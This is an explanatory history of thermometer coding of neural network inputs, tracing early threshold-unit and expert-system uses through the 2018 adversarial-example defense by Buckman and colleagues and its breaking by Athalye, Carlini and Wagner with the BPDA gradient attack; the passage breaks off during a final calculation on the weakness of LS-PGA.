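# Thermometer coding of neural network inputs, from Gallant's 1993 textbook to the broken adversarial defense of 2018

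## What thermometer coding is, and how early neural networks used it

Thermometer coding turns a number into a row of bits before a neural network reads it. The designer picks a series of rising thresholds and gives each one a bit. A bit is 1 if the number has reached its threshold and 0 if it has not, so the ones fill the row from one end, like the liquid in a thermometer. Engineers were using the code by the late 1980s, when ordinary binary numerals had proved awkward for feeding quantities to a network. Buckman, Roy and colleagues (2018), in *Thermometer Encoding*, proposed thermometer coding as a defense against adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately changed slightly to make a model misclassify them. Linneberg and Jorgensen note in *Discretization methods for encoding of continuous input variables for Boolean neural networks* that it is also a common input format for weightless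 neural networks, which learn by storing bit patterns in lookup tables instead of adjusting weights.

### One number in four codes

If we cut a scale from 0 to 1 into ten equal buckets, numbered 0 to 9, the number 0.66 falls into bucket 6, which runs from 0.6 up to 0.7. We call 6 its level.

The simplest choice is to give the network the number 0.66 on a single input. Ordinary binary writes the level, 6, as 0110. A one-hot code (older papers say "place code") has one bit per bucket and turns on only the bit for the bucket containing the number, which gives 0000001000. The thermometer code, with thresholds at 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.0, gives 1111110000, because 0.66 exceeds six of the ten thresholds.

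| Number | Level | Binary | One-hot | Thermometer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 | 1 | 0001 | 0100000000 | 1000000000 |
| 0.66 | 6 | 0110 | 0000001000 | 1111110000 |
| 0.74 | 7 | 0111 | 0000000100 | 1111111000 |
| 0.85 | 8 | 1000 | 0000000010 | 1111111100 |

Given k thresholds t₁ < t₂ < … < tₖ, the bit Tᵢ(x) is 1 if x ≥ tᵢ and 0 otherwise. (In the example, the tenth bit is 1 only when the number is exactly 1, so we can ignore it.) Authors disagree about which end of the row should fill first. In *comp.ai.neural-nets FAQ, Part 2 of 7*, a guide posted to the internet discussion group of that name, Sarle (2002) writes the codes for three ordered categories as 111, 011 and 001. The direction doesn't affect what a network can learn. From here on, this report fills the row from the left, so 0.66 is 1111110000.

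The distance between two codes does make a difference. It is usually measured by the Hamming distance, the number of positions in which they differ. Thermometer codes of levels a and b differ in exactly |a − b| bits, so closer numbers have closer codes. Two different one-hot codes always differ in 2 bits, whether the numbers are neighbors or at opposite ends of the scale. Binary is worse, because adjacent numbers can have very different codes. For example, 7 and 8 are 0111 and 1000, which differ in all four bits.

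Penz, in *Closeness code and method*, a Texas Instruments patent first filed in March 1987, gave an example of how binary coding can cause errors. He considered a memory network that recalls whichever stored pattern is nearest to its input. If it has stored 16 and 1 and the input is 15, it recalls 1, because in five-bit binary 15 differs from 16 in five places and from 1 in only three (Penz counted two). His remedy was related to the thermometer code, which he likened to a bar graph. It represents a number by a short block of ones that slides along the row as the number grows. With a block of four, the Hamming distance is twice the difference between the numbers until the difference reaches 4, and then it stays at 8, whereas thermometer distances keep growing with the difference.

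### What one unit can learn from it

A threshold unit, the building block of the earliest neural networks, multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and a constant called the bias, and fires if the total is above zero. If its only input is a raw temperature x, the total is wx + b, a straight line that crosses zero at most once. The unit can learn to fire above 38 degrees or below 36 degrees, but no choice of w and b will make it fire only between 36 and 38.

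With thermometer bits the same unit can do it. For a number at level a, the first a bits are on and the rest are off, so the total is

b + w₁ + w₂ + … + wₐ.

Each weight is the amount the total changes when the number reaches that threshold. The total takes the values h₀, h₁, h₂ and so on at successive levels if the bias b is h₀ and each weight wᵢ is hᵢ − hᵢ₋₁. So a weighted sum of thermometer bits can be any step function of the number, as long as the steps fall on the thresholds. In the temperature example, with a threshold at every degree, the weight is +1 at 36, −1 at 38 and zero elsewhere, and the bias is −½. The total is then −½ below 36, +½ from 36 up to 38, and −½ from 38 on.

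When a unit receives several thermometer-coded numbers, its total is a sum of separate step functions, one for each number. A single unit therefore cannot respond only when two numbers are both high or both low, however fine the thresholds. That requires at least one more layer of units.

One-hot bits let the unit compute exactly the same functions. If the one-hot bias is zero, the weight on bucket a is the height of the staircase at level a, so the one-hot weights are running sums of the thermometer weights, starting from the thermometer bias. Conversely, Sarle pointed out that the thermometer weights are the differences between successive one-hot weights, so any network with one-hot inputs can be matched by a thermometer network with identical outputs. The thermometer code therefore does not by itself force a network to respect the order of the levels. Sarle advised that a truly ordinal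 input requires forbidding negative weights on every bit but the first.

A network does learn differently under the two codes, however, as the classic perceptron rule shows. After a mistake, the rule adds the input row to the weights or subtracts it. Suppose the mistake came at level 6. Under one-hot coding, only one weight changes and, leaving the bias aside, the totals at every other level stay the same. Under thermometer coding, the first six weights all change by 1, which shifts the total by 3 at level 3 and by 6 at level 6 and above. In general, a correction at level a under thermometer coding shifts the total at level b by the smaller of a and b, so one example also changes the network's response to levels that have not yet appeared in training.

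The spread is lopsided because higher numbers switch on more bits and so cause bigger corrections. Writing the bits as −1 and +1 instead of 0 and 1 removes the imbalance. The shift at level b then becomes k − 2|a − b|, which is largest at the level of the mistake and falls off evenly on both sides. Sarle recommended −1 and +1 for binary inputs for more general reasons. He trained a hundred networks with each convention on a small parity problem. Very few of the networks using 0 and 1 found a good solution, while those using −1 and +1 did much better.

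Weight decay, a common training method that nudges all weights toward zero, also affects the two codes differently. With one-hot coding it pulls every level toward the overall average, while with thermometer coding it pulls each level toward its neighbors, which is usually the more sensible guess about a quantity.

Thermometer coding uses k inputs for each number instead of one, so the first layer needs k times as many weights. It also loses precision. The network cannot distinguish 0.61 from 0.69, because both become the same row of bits. Adding levels recovers the precision but requires more inputs. Sarle noted that a single numeric input is often effective for ordered categories, because it already preserves their order and a network with enough hidden units (units between input and output) can compute from it any function that the codes allow. Someone working with a single layer of threshold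 units did not have that option.

### Threshold units, from adaptive controllers to Gallant's book

People who built such single-layer machines ran into the problem early. Widrow (1964), in *Pattern Recognition and Adaptive Control*, proposed controllers built from Adaline, his trainable threshold unit, which would receive the state of the controlled system as a pattern. Gaines and Quarmby (1968), in *The convergence of adaptive pattern classifiers in control systems*, placed a coder between the controlled system's continuous signals and a threshold unit that accepted only binary patterns. In one of their experiments, two simulated boats learned to cross a river 1,000 feet wide, and each boat's controller received the boat's distance from the bank and angle to the current as a 20-bit pattern.

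They stressed that the choice of code matters because a threshold unit can implement only a tiny fraction of the possible rules on its input bits. They wrote that the fullest study of the question was by F. W. Smith, a collaborator of Widrow's, for decisions that depend on continuous inputs without cross-product terms. Such decisions rest on a sum of functions of one variable each, and a threshold unit can approximate any such sum from either thermometer bits or one-hot bits. Neither Gaines and Quarmby nor Widrow's abstract names the thermometer code, so the 1960s work shows that something like it was needed but not when it was first used.

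Stephen Gallant, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, used threshold units to build expert systems, programs that diagnose or classify from a store of knowledge. He wanted to avoid the slow work of extracting rules from a human expert. *Automated Generation of Connectionist Expert Systems For Problems Involving Noise and Redundancy* (Gallant, 1987) describes MACIE (Matrix Controlled Inference Engine), which uses a trained network as its knowledge base. The program draws conclusions from a matrix of whole-number weights, asks the user for missing facts, and justifies its answers with if-then rules, although it stores no such rules. The weights come from the pocket algorithm, Gallant's variant of perceptron learning. When no set of weights fits all the examples, the ordinary perceptron rule keeps changing the weights indefinitely. The pocket algorithm saves ("in its pocket") the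 weights that have had the longest run of correct answers so far.

Gallant's worked example was a fault finder for an imaginary lemonade factory, with eight unreliable gauges and nine possible diagnoses. After 10,000 training steps, which took about a minute, it got roughly 810 out of 1,000 noisy cases right, compared with 513 for always giving the most common answer. Every gauge is a true-or-false variable, even the temperature, where "true" means that something is wrong, so the variable doesn't record how far off the reading is. Gallant emphasized that groups of true-or-false variables can represent other kinds of variable, and referred readers to a paper of his from 1985. One-hot and thermometer groups both fit that description. Thermometer coding suits MACIE rather well, since each bit is a statement, such as "the temperature is at least 38", that can serve as a condition in an if-then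 rule.

Gallant (1993) gathered this line of work into a 365-page textbook, *Neural network learning and expert systems*. Its second chapter, "Representation issues", comes before any learning method. The pocket algorithm follows in the third chapter and the details of MACIE in the fifteenth. By 1993, the thermometer code had already drawn published criticism under another name.

### The objections of a rival inventor

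David Wecker of the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation criticized thermometer coding while patenting a code of his own. In *Numeric encoding method and apparatus for neural networks*, a patent granted in November 1990, he described "temperature scale encoding" as a method engineers had used to avoid the problems with binary. The European version, Wecker (1996), *Numeric encoding and decoding method and apparatus for neural networks*, gives the first filing date as June 1989, four years before Gallant's book. Wecker also criticized binary, asserting that a network fed binary numerals spends up to 90 percent of its computing time learning how binary numbers work. He accepted that the temperature scale was easier for a network, but raised three objections to it.

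His first objection was that thermometer coding takes too many bits. Sixteen binary bits can distinguish 65,536 values, while a thermometer code needs 65,536 bits to do the same. The arithmetic is correct, but it matters only for applications that need that many levels, unlike a fever chart.

He also complained that the code carries no information about which bits are adjacent, so that the network must learn that bit 7 is next to bit 6. This seems weak. Bit 7 never comes on unless bit 6 is on as well, and every training example displays that regularity. The complaint applies with more force to one-hot coding, where every pair of bits looks like every other pair. (Wecker made it there too, under the name "grey scale".)

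The last objection was that large numbers switch on more bits and so deliver more "energy" to the network, which must then learn that small values are equally important. This is the same lopsidedness as in the perceptron corrections. It occurs when bits are written as 0 and 1, but disappears with −1 and +1, which Gallant used in MACIE.

Wecker's code splits a binary number into groups of three bits and replaces each group with ten bits, of which three neighboring ones are on. It needs only 60 inputs to represent 65,536 values, and the same number of inputs are on for every value. But as in ordinary binary, adjacent numbers can have very different codes, which happens here when counting up carries from one group into the next. The codes for 7 and 8 differ in eight places, while those for 7 and 0 differ in only six.

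### Experiments with short and long lines

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad and two colleagues ran experiments that bear on which code is easier to learn, though they were studying categorical perception, the tendency to see things in the same category as more alike, and things in different categories as less alike, than their physical differences warrant. In *Categorical Perception and the Evolution of Supervised Learning in Neural Nets*, Harnad, Hanson and Lubin (1991) trained small networks to sort "lines" of eight lengths into short and long. They first trained each network to reproduce its input, then added the sorting task and measured how the distances between the network's internal representations of the lines changed.

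The lines were coded in six ways, three of them place codes and three thermometer codes. Each type had a discrete version, a coarse version in which activity spilled over onto neighboring inputs, and a version with sharpened edges. A line of length 4 was 00010000 in the discrete place code, 11110000 in the discrete thermometer code, and .90 .99 .99 .90 .1 .001 0 0 in the coarse thermometer code. Categorical perception appeared under all six codes, but networks failed to learn the sorting task most often with the discrete place code and especially the sharpened one. Before sorting began, the discrete place code had left all the lines equally far apart, while under the thermometer codes the distances grew with the difference in length.

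A follow-up paper, *Learned Categorical Perception in Neural Nets* (Harnad, Hanson and Lubin, 1995), used twelve line lengths and three categories. In one test, the networks learned to sort only the shortest and longest line of each category, then had to sort the six lengths in between. The network with the coarse thermometer code sorted these six correctly, but the one with the discrete place code did not.

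That comparison changes both the type of code and its coarseness, so the result can't be credited to the thermometer code alone. The 1991 experiments suggest that coarseness accounted for much of the effect. When Harnad and colleagues left out individual lines in those experiments, the effect of sorting carried over to the missing lines only under the coarse codings. The two studies measured somewhat different outcomes, since the earlier one tracked distances inside the network and the later one tracked correct sorting. Still, neither study shows a plain thermometer code of zeros and ones filling a gap that a coarse place code could not.

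The useful property may be overlap, which a code can have in several ways. In *Representation of Variables and Their Values in Neural Networks*, Wiles (1993) found that overlap in a network's target outputs had a large effect. Her networks had to encode two or three variables, each with up to 14 values, in two hidden units per variable and then reproduce them. When the target for each value was a block of consecutive ones, wrapping around at the end of the row, every network met the first success criterion in under 500 passes through the data, most in under 100. In exploratory runs with one-hot targets, the larger networks had not succeeded after 500 passes.

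## 2017 to 2018: thermometer coding proposed as a defense against adversarial examples

In 2017 four researchers at Google Brain, Jacob Buckman, Aurko Roy, Colin Raffel and Ian Goodfellow, proposed thermometer coding as a way to make image classifiers harder to fool. They presented the work that year at workshops of the NIPS machine learning conference, and in 2018 at ICLR, another large conference. Their workshop paper cites no earlier work on thermometer codes. They came to the code from a theory about why classifiers are so easy to fool.

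### How attackers fool a classifier

An image classifier takes pixel values and returns a score for each class. An attacker makes an adversarial example by changing the pixel values so slightly that a person still sees the same picture. Researchers limit the change in each value to at most ε (epsilon), measured on a scale from 0 to 1. For small color photographs, ε is usually 0.031, about 8 steps on the 256-step scale of ordinary digital images.

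A model's robust accuracy is the share of test images that it still classifies correctly under a stated attack and ε. The definition has to include the attack because a weak attack makes any model look robust. A white-box attacker has full access to the model, including its weights. A black-box attacker doesn't have the weights, and often builds adversarial examples on a different model because these frequently fool the target too.

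White-box attackers mostly work with gradients. Training a network involves calculating how the loss, a measure of how wrong the network is, would respond to a small change in each weight. The same calculation works for each pixel value. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used it for the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step:

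x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

Here x is the image, L is the loss and ∇ₓL is its gradient with respect to the pixel values. The step moves every pixel value by ε in whichever direction raises the loss. With ε = 0.25, one step made a network misclassify 89.4 percent of the handwritten digits in MNIST, a standard test set.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps instead. It recalculates the gradient after each one and pulls back any value that has strayed more than ε from the original. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, built their defense on it. Their method, adversarial training, attacks the network throughout its training and teaches it the right answers for the altered images. In symbols, it looks for the weights θ that minimize the average over the training data of

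max L(θ, x + δ, y), taken over every δ whose entries lie between −ε and ε,

where y is the correct label. PGD supplies an approximate answer to the inner maximization.

On CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs in ten classes, an adversarially trained network had 50.0 percent accuracy against a 7-step PGD attack and 45.8 percent against a 20-step one. The training lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 95.2 to 87.3 percent. Training against FGSM alone gave no resistance to PGD at this ε.

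Mądry and colleagues also had a reason to expect that resistance to PGD would carry over to other attacks. When they started PGD from 100,000 random points around the same image, it produced many different altered images, all with nearly the same loss. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients would do much better. The conjecture concerns networks whose gradients an attacker can follow, but a thermometer code has no useful gradient.

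### The linearity argument

Early explanations of adversarial examples blamed the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks. Goodfellow and colleagues argued the reverse, that networks are too linear. Take a model that multiplies each pixel value xᵢ by a weight wᵢ and adds up the results. An attacker who raises every value with a positive weight by ε, and lowers every value with a negative weight by ε, changes the total by

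ε (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|).

Each change is small, but they all shift the total in the same direction, so with weights of a given average size the effect grows in proportion to the number of pixels. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 32 × 32 pixels with three color values each, or 3,072 numbers. If every weight is 0.05 or −0.05, an ε of 0.031 can shift the total by about 4.8. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel and typically shift it by about 0.09.

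That is why random noise is a poor substitute for an attack. A linear classifier that misclassified only 1.6 percent of 3s and 7s got 99 percent of them wrong under FGSM with ε = 0.25.

Deep networks are not linear, but their designers choose nearly linear components because these are easier to train. Goodfellow's main evidence that the argument about linear models also applies to deep networks was the success of FGSM, which treats the network as if it were linear. As a remedy, he and his colleagues tried units that respond strongly only near one particular point. A shallow network of these units still made many mistakes under attack, but with very low confidence. Every deeper version that was nonlinear enough to resist the attack fitted even its training data badly.

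Later work has cast doubt on the theory. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) examined the path from an image to its FGSM version and found that the network's response bends more often along it than in a random direction. This rules out the strict claim that both images lie on one linear piece, though the response could still follow a roughly straight line through many small bends. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) raised PGD as a second difficulty, because if networks were linear at this scale, a single step would be the best possible attack and further steps would gain nothing. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, wrote that researchers still had no consensus on the basic mechanism. They suspect superposition, the packing of more features into a network than it has neurons.

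### Why a row of bits and not a rounded number

Goodfellow (2017), in *Defending Against Adversarial Examples*, a workshop talk, described the problem as a conflict between two needs. To train a network, changing a weight must have a large, predictable effect. To defend it, changing an input must have a "small or unpredictable effect". Nonlinear hidden layers help with the defense but spoil the training. His team's idea was to put all the extra nonlinearity into a fixed step at the input, where there is nothing to train, and to leave the rest of the network alone. PixelRNN, an image generator from 2016, had worked well with one-hot codes for its pixel values, so they knew that a network could learn from inputs of this kind. (An unpredictable effect, of course, protects a model only until somebody learns to predict it.)

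In *Feature Squeezing* (2017), Weilin Xu, David Evans and Yanjun Qi had already proposed the simpler fixed step of rounding each pixel value to fewer levels. Rounding might turn 0.66 into 0.65, which is still a single number that the network multiplies by a single weight.

Rounding the inputs does not help a linear model. With 16 levels, neighboring rounded values are 0.0625 apart, about twice the usual ε. The attacker can push most values across only one threshold, and for about half of them that threshold lies in the direction that helps the attack. Each of those values then jumps by about 2ε, so the total still changes by roughly ε times the sum of the |wᵢ|, as it would without rounding.

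With a thermometer code, crossing a threshold changes the total by that bit's weight rather than by a fixed slope times a distance. Training can make the weight tiny at thresholds that an attacker might exploit and large at thresholds that separate, for instance, ink from paper. Buckman and colleagues pointed out that this remains true with 256 levels, where the code preserves everything in an ordinary digital image and rounding alone would leave the image unchanged.

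One-hot codes offer the same freedom, and the team tested both one-hot and thermometer codes. The team expected thermometer codes to do better because they keep similar pixel values close together.

The argument has a gap, though, because the effects of 3,072 separate values still add up, as they did in the linear model. Thermometer coding allows each effect to be small, but only training can make it small, and ordinary training does not optimize for this.

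### Two attacks on a row of bits

Adversarial training needs an attack to train against, and PGD did not work here because it relies on the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values. A tiny change in a pixel value usually leaves every bit unchanged, so this gradient is zero almost everywhere and does not exist at the thresholds. But the network that takes the bits as input is ordinary, so an attacker can still calculate how its loss responds to each bit. The team built two attacks that use this calculation.

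Both begin with a mask, a list of the buckets that each color value can reach without moving more than ε. At the CIFAR-10 settings, 16 levels and ε = 0.031, the list is very short. The attacker can place a value anywhere in a window 0.062 wide, and the thresholds are 0.0625 apart. The window is just too narrow to hold two thresholds and nearly always holds one. The value 0.66, for example, can rise to 0.691, past the threshold at 0.6875, but can fall only to 0.629, which is not quite far enough to cross the one at 0.625. So the attacker has two codes to choose from:

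1111111111000000 or 1111111111100000

At these settings, the attacker can flip a bit for all but the nine darkest and nine brightest of the 256 values in an ordinary digital image, by pushing the value across a threshold. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, explains the defense partly as a way of removing small changes, since a change that stays inside a bucket has no effect. That cannot be the explanation here, because so few values are confined to their buckets.

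Two choices per value still make 2³⁰⁷² possible images, so the attacker needs a way to search. The first attack, Discrete Gradient Ascent (DGA), puts every value into a random bucket from its list. It then calculates the gradient of the loss with respect to the bits and estimates, for each reachable bucket, how much the loss would rise if the value moved there:

harm(a) = (code of bucket a − current code) · gradient

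The paper prints the subtraction in reverse order, which would select the least harmful bucket. The procedure moves every value to its most harmful bucket at the same time, then repeats. When the two available codes differ in one bit, as they do for 0.66, the estimate depends only on the gradient at that bit.

DGA has to jump from one complete code to another at every step. The second attack, Logit-Space Projected Gradient Ascent (LS-PGA), lets a value sit between buckets while the search goes on:

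1. Give every reachable bucket a random starting score, called a logit, and give every other bucket a score of minus infinity.
2. Turn the scores u into probabilities with a softmax, in which bucket a receives exp(u_a/T) divided by the sum of the same expression over all buckets. The temperature T starts at 1.
3. Add up the probabilities cumulatively to get a softened thermometer code, in which each bit is the probability of lying above its threshold. If the two buckets open to 0.66 have probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, the code is ten ones, then 0.3, then five zeros.
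4. Feed the softened codes to the network, calculate how the loss responds to each score, and move the scores a little in the direction that raises it.
5. Lower the temperature by a factor of 1.2 and return to step 2. A lower temperature favors the leading bucket. Even if the scores never moved, seven rounds of cooling would turn 0.7 and 0.3 into about 0.95 and 0.05.
6. After the last round, put each value into the bucket with the highest score and write out its proper code of zeros and ones.

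The final step ensures that the result is the code of an actual image within ε of the original. It is needed because a real image's code never contains a fractional value such as 0.3.

LS-PGA was a stronger attack than DGA in every case, so the team used it for both training and testing. On MNIST, thermometer models kept 93.88 percent accuracy when the attack used a step size of 0.001 and 93.74 percent when it used 1.0. The team concluded that the step size was not critical, but a thousandfold increase might also have made little difference because the attack was failing at both settings.

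### What the experiments found

Buckman and colleagues compared four ways of presenting a pixel value to the network. For CIFAR-10 they used a 30-layer Wide ResNet, a standard image network. The attacks had 7 steps and an ε of 0.031, and adversarial training used only altered images. The table gives the percentage of test images classified correctly. The attack was PGD for plain and rounded numbers and LS-PGA for the two codes.

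| Input | Ordinary training, unaltered images | Ordinary training, under attack | Adversarial training, unaltered images | Adversarial training, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain number | 94.29 | 1.66 | 87.67 | 41.78 |
| Rounded number | 93.49 | 3.57 | 85.75 | 42.09 |
| One-hot code | 93.26 | 53.11 | 88.67 | 67.83 |
| Thermometer code | 94.22 | 50.50 | 89.88 | 79.16 |

Rounding made almost no difference, as the arithmetic suggests. With thermometer coding alone, the network appeared to classify half the attacked images correctly, and with adversarial training as well, nearly four in five. In their abstract, Buckman and colleagues compare this 79.16 percent with the 50.0 percent that Mądry's team had reported. Their own replication of that method reached only 41.78 percent, which makes the gain larger. All these results are for white-box attacks, and those for the two codes are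 reliable only if LS-PGA is a strong attack. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) soon showed that it was weak.

Some of the results looked odd even at the time. After ordinary training, the thermometer model did slightly worse against a single-step attack (48.50 percent) than against seven steps of LS-PGA (50.50 percent), although more steps should make an attack stronger.

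Under white-box attack, models with thermometer codes were 61.88 percent accurate with 4 levels, 79.16 percent with 16, and 69.37 percent with 64. These figures do not support the authors' statement that fewer levels made models more robust, probably because wide buckets absorb more of the attacker's changes. With 4 levels, only values within 0.031 of one of the three thresholds can change bucket, which is less than a fifth of the scale. Far fewer values could change bucket than with 16 levels, yet accuracy under attack was lower.

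Results on other image sets varied widely. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, thermometer coding raised the accuracy of adversarially trained models under attack from 59.63 to 94.77 percent. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, accuracy under attack reached only 26.85 percent with thermometer coding, and Goodfellow described the results in his slides as "still very broken".

The gain on MNIST was tiny. The abstract reports an improvement from 93.20 to 94.30 percent, but the second figure belongs to the one-hot model. The thermometer model scored 94.02 percent, a little below the 94.23 percent for plain rounding. Without adversarial training, thermometer coding gave no protection on MNIST whatsoever, with 0 percent accuracy under attack. (One of Goodfellow's slides asked the audience to "please quit caring about MNIST".)

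The authors offered several kinds of evidence that the code worked for the reason they had proposed. They ruled out the network's larger size as the cause, since the code added only 0.08 percent more weights to the CIFAR-10 network. They also drew a straight line from an MNIST image through its adversarial version and plotted the class probabilities along it. The plot consisted mostly of straight segments for a network with plain inputs, but was jagged for the thermometer network. This shows that the code made the network less linear. It does not show that adversarial examples became rarer, because a jagged surface also makes them harder for a gradient attack to find.

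A third plot shows the mechanism. Most MNIST pixels are close to 0 (black) or 1 (white). In the adversarially trained network, the learned weights formed a step-like function of pixel value that was almost flat within 0.3 of either end. An attacker could change each pixel by at most 0.3, the ε used in training.

The same mechanism probably explains the weakness that Buckman and colleagues reported. When they attacked MNIST models with a larger ε than the 0.3 used in training, accuracy collapsed at once for models with coded inputs but declined more gradually for models with plain inputs. Raising a black pixel by 0.3 leaves it just below the threshold at 0.3125. A slightly larger ε lets an attacker cross that threshold and flip a bit that no attack on a black pixel had flipped during training, so training had not pushed the network to limit the effect of that flip.

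## February 2018: how the defense was broken

In February 2018, Anish Athalye of MIT and Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner of the University of California, Berkeley, reported that thermometer coding gave no measurable protection of its own. LS-PGA, the attack Buckman's team had built to find adversarial examples, had missed most of them. Athalye and colleagues found them with a modified version of ordinary PGD, which reduced the CIFAR-10 accuracy of a thermometer model without adversarial training from 50 percent to zero.

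### Defenses that spoil the gradient

PGD needs a gradient that leads toward higher loss. If a defense spoils the gradient, PGD fails even if adversarial examples exist within ε. Researchers already called this gradient masking and knew that it was an incomplete defense. Some networks learn misleading gradients during training. Athalye and colleagues introduced the term "obfuscated gradients" for masking that the design of the defense makes inevitable, and described three ways this can happen.

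A shattered gradient is missing or wrong, often because a step in the calculation has no useful slope. Stochastic gradients come from defenses that make random choices on each run, so the gradient from one run is a poor guide to the next. Vanishing or exploding gradients occur when a defense sends the image through a very long chain of calculations, and the gradient shrinks to almost nothing or grows enormous on the way back.

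Thermometer coding shatters the gradient. Athalye and colleagues accepted that Buckman's team had meant the code to make networks less linear, but argued that the measured robustness came from the shattered gradient instead.

### Warning signs in the published tables

Athalye and colleagues listed several signs of a masked gradient, and every masking defense they knew of showed at least one:

- A single-step attack beats an attack with many steps.
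- A black-box attack beats a white-box attack.
- An attack with no limit on ε still fails on some images, although it could simply replace each image with a different one.
- Random search, with 100,000 or more tries within ε, finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.
- A larger ε does not make the attack more successful.

Two of these signs were already visible in the defense's own results. One was an odd result on CIFAR-10, where a single step lowered the accuracy of the thermometer model without adversarial training by 2 points more than seven steps of LS-PGA did.

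The black-box results were much more damaging. Buckman and colleagues had also tested their adversarially trained thermometer model on adversarial examples made on another network. These cut its CIFAR-10 accuracy to 67.96 percent, whereas the white-box attack had left it at 79.16 percent. A white-box attacker can ignore the weights and use the same examples, so the model's accuracy under the best white-box attack could be no higher than 67.96 percent, about 11 points below the reported white-box figure.

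On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, the thermometer model kept 48.67 percent accuracy against transferred examples and 94.77 percent against white-box ones. An adversarially trained network with plain inputs had kept 59.63 percent under white-box attack. The thermometer model therefore did worse against an attacker with less access than the model it was supposed to improve on had done against one with more. The transfer results were in a companion to the table that seemed to show the defense's greatest success.

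The signs are not a complete test, though. On MNIST, accuracy had collapsed when ε was raised above 0.3, as it should, so checking only for the last sign would have revealed no problem.

### BPDA on one pixel

A thermometer model calculates f(T(x)), where x is the image, T is the thermometer code, and f is an ordinary network that takes the code as input. Software finds the gradient in two passes. The forward pass runs the image through the model to get the loss. The backward pass works from the loss back to the pixels, multiplying by the slope of each step. The slope of T is zero, so the gradient at the pixels is also zero and gives the attacker no information about how to change them.

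Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA) keeps the real model on the forward pass. On the backward pass, it replaces the slope of the troublesome step with that of a similar but smoother function. In the simplest case, the defense's output looks much like its input, as with JPEG compression or rounding, and the attacker can use a slope of 1 on the backward pass, as if the step weren't there. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues had described this trick, the straight-through estimator, in 2013 for training networks with hard on-off units.

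A slope of 1 is not enough for a thermometer code, which turns one number into many bits. Athalye and colleagues gave each bit its own stand-in. For bit i, with threshold tᵢ, it is

Sᵢ(x) = min(max(x − tᵢ, 0), 1).

This is zero until x reaches the threshold and then rises with a slope of 1. Take a pixel value of 0.66 and ten levels:

| Bit | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
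| True code | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stand-in | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Slope of stand-in | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The slopes are the same as the code. If gᵢ is the gradient of the loss with respect to bit i, the pixel's approximate gradient at level a is the sum over the bits that are on:

g₁ + g₂ + … + gₐ.

(The paper states that rounding the stand-in down, with a "floor", recovers the code. That would turn every entry in the example into 0. Rounding up gives 1111110000, the code that the paper itself prints for 0.66. The slip does not affect the attack as described, which uses the true code going forward and only the slopes coming back.)

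With this gradient, the attacker can run PGD on the pixel values as usual. Suppose the first six gradients add up to +0.5. PGD raises the pixel value, and if ε is 0.05, it can push the value past 0.7, which switches on bit 7. If that bit's gradient is −0.8 and the others haven't changed, the new sum is −0.3, and the next step lowers the pixel value.

The example also shows how crude the approximation is. A small rise from 0.66 can flip only bit 7, which the sum leaves out, yet the sum includes bits 1 to 5, which the attacker cannot reach. Athalye and colleagues justified BPDA by its results, arguing that slightly inaccurate gradients are still useful over many steps. An attacker can tolerate the inaccuracy because running the real model on the finished image shows whether the attack worked. They pointed out that one successful method is enough to break a defense, whereas a defender has to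 show that no attack succeeds.

Keeping the true code on the forward pass also matters. If the attacker used the stand-in in both directions, the network would receive values such as 0.56 and 0.46 in place of ones. The network was not trained on such rows, so its gradient there may have little to do with its behavior on real codes. Athalye and colleagues found that using the stand-in on both passes made the attack on thermometer coding many times less effective. LS-PGA probably has a milder version of this problem, because its softened codes also contain fractions.

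### What was left of the defense

Buckman's team had not released its source code when Athalye and colleagues wrote their paper, so Athalye's team built and trained its own thermometer models. Under the LS-PGA attack, its adversarially trained model had the same 80 percent accuracy as the original paper reported. This makes it unlikely that the defense failed only because Athalye's team had copied it badly.

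Without adversarial training, BPDA left the thermometer model with 1 percent accuracy at ε = 0.015 and 0 percent at ε = 0.031. Athalye and colleagues concluded that this was no measurable improvement on a standard network. If the model had 16 levels, as in the original experiments, only about half of all possible pixel values can change bucket at ε = 0.015, but that was enough to make the network misclassify nearly every image.

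For thermometer-coded networks with adversarial training, accuracy at ε = 0.031 fell from 80 to 30 percent, though an earlier version of the paper gave 20 percent. With adversarial training on plain pixel values, accuracy was 47 percent in the paper's summary table and about 50 percent in its graph. Adding the thermometer code therefore weakened the best available defense.

Athalye and colleagues attributed the failure to training against LS-PGA, a comparatively weak attack, which left the model unable to resist a stronger one. If they are right, the 30 percent accuracy reflects the choice of training attack as much as the thermometer code. A thermometer network can imitate a network with rounded inputs by giving all the bits of a pixel equal weights, and Buckman's team had found that rounded inputs did about as well as plain ones under adversarial training. A thermometer model trained against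 BPDA might therefore match ordinary adversarial training, or possibly do better, but Athalye and colleagues reported no such model.

### How weak was LS-PGA?

A rough calculation, which is in neither paper, supports the claim that LS-PGA was weak. With the printed CIFAR-10 settings of 7 steps and a step size of 0.01, a bucket's score can move by at most 0.07 during the attack. But the scores start at random values with a standard deviation of 1, and the bucket with the highest final score is selected.

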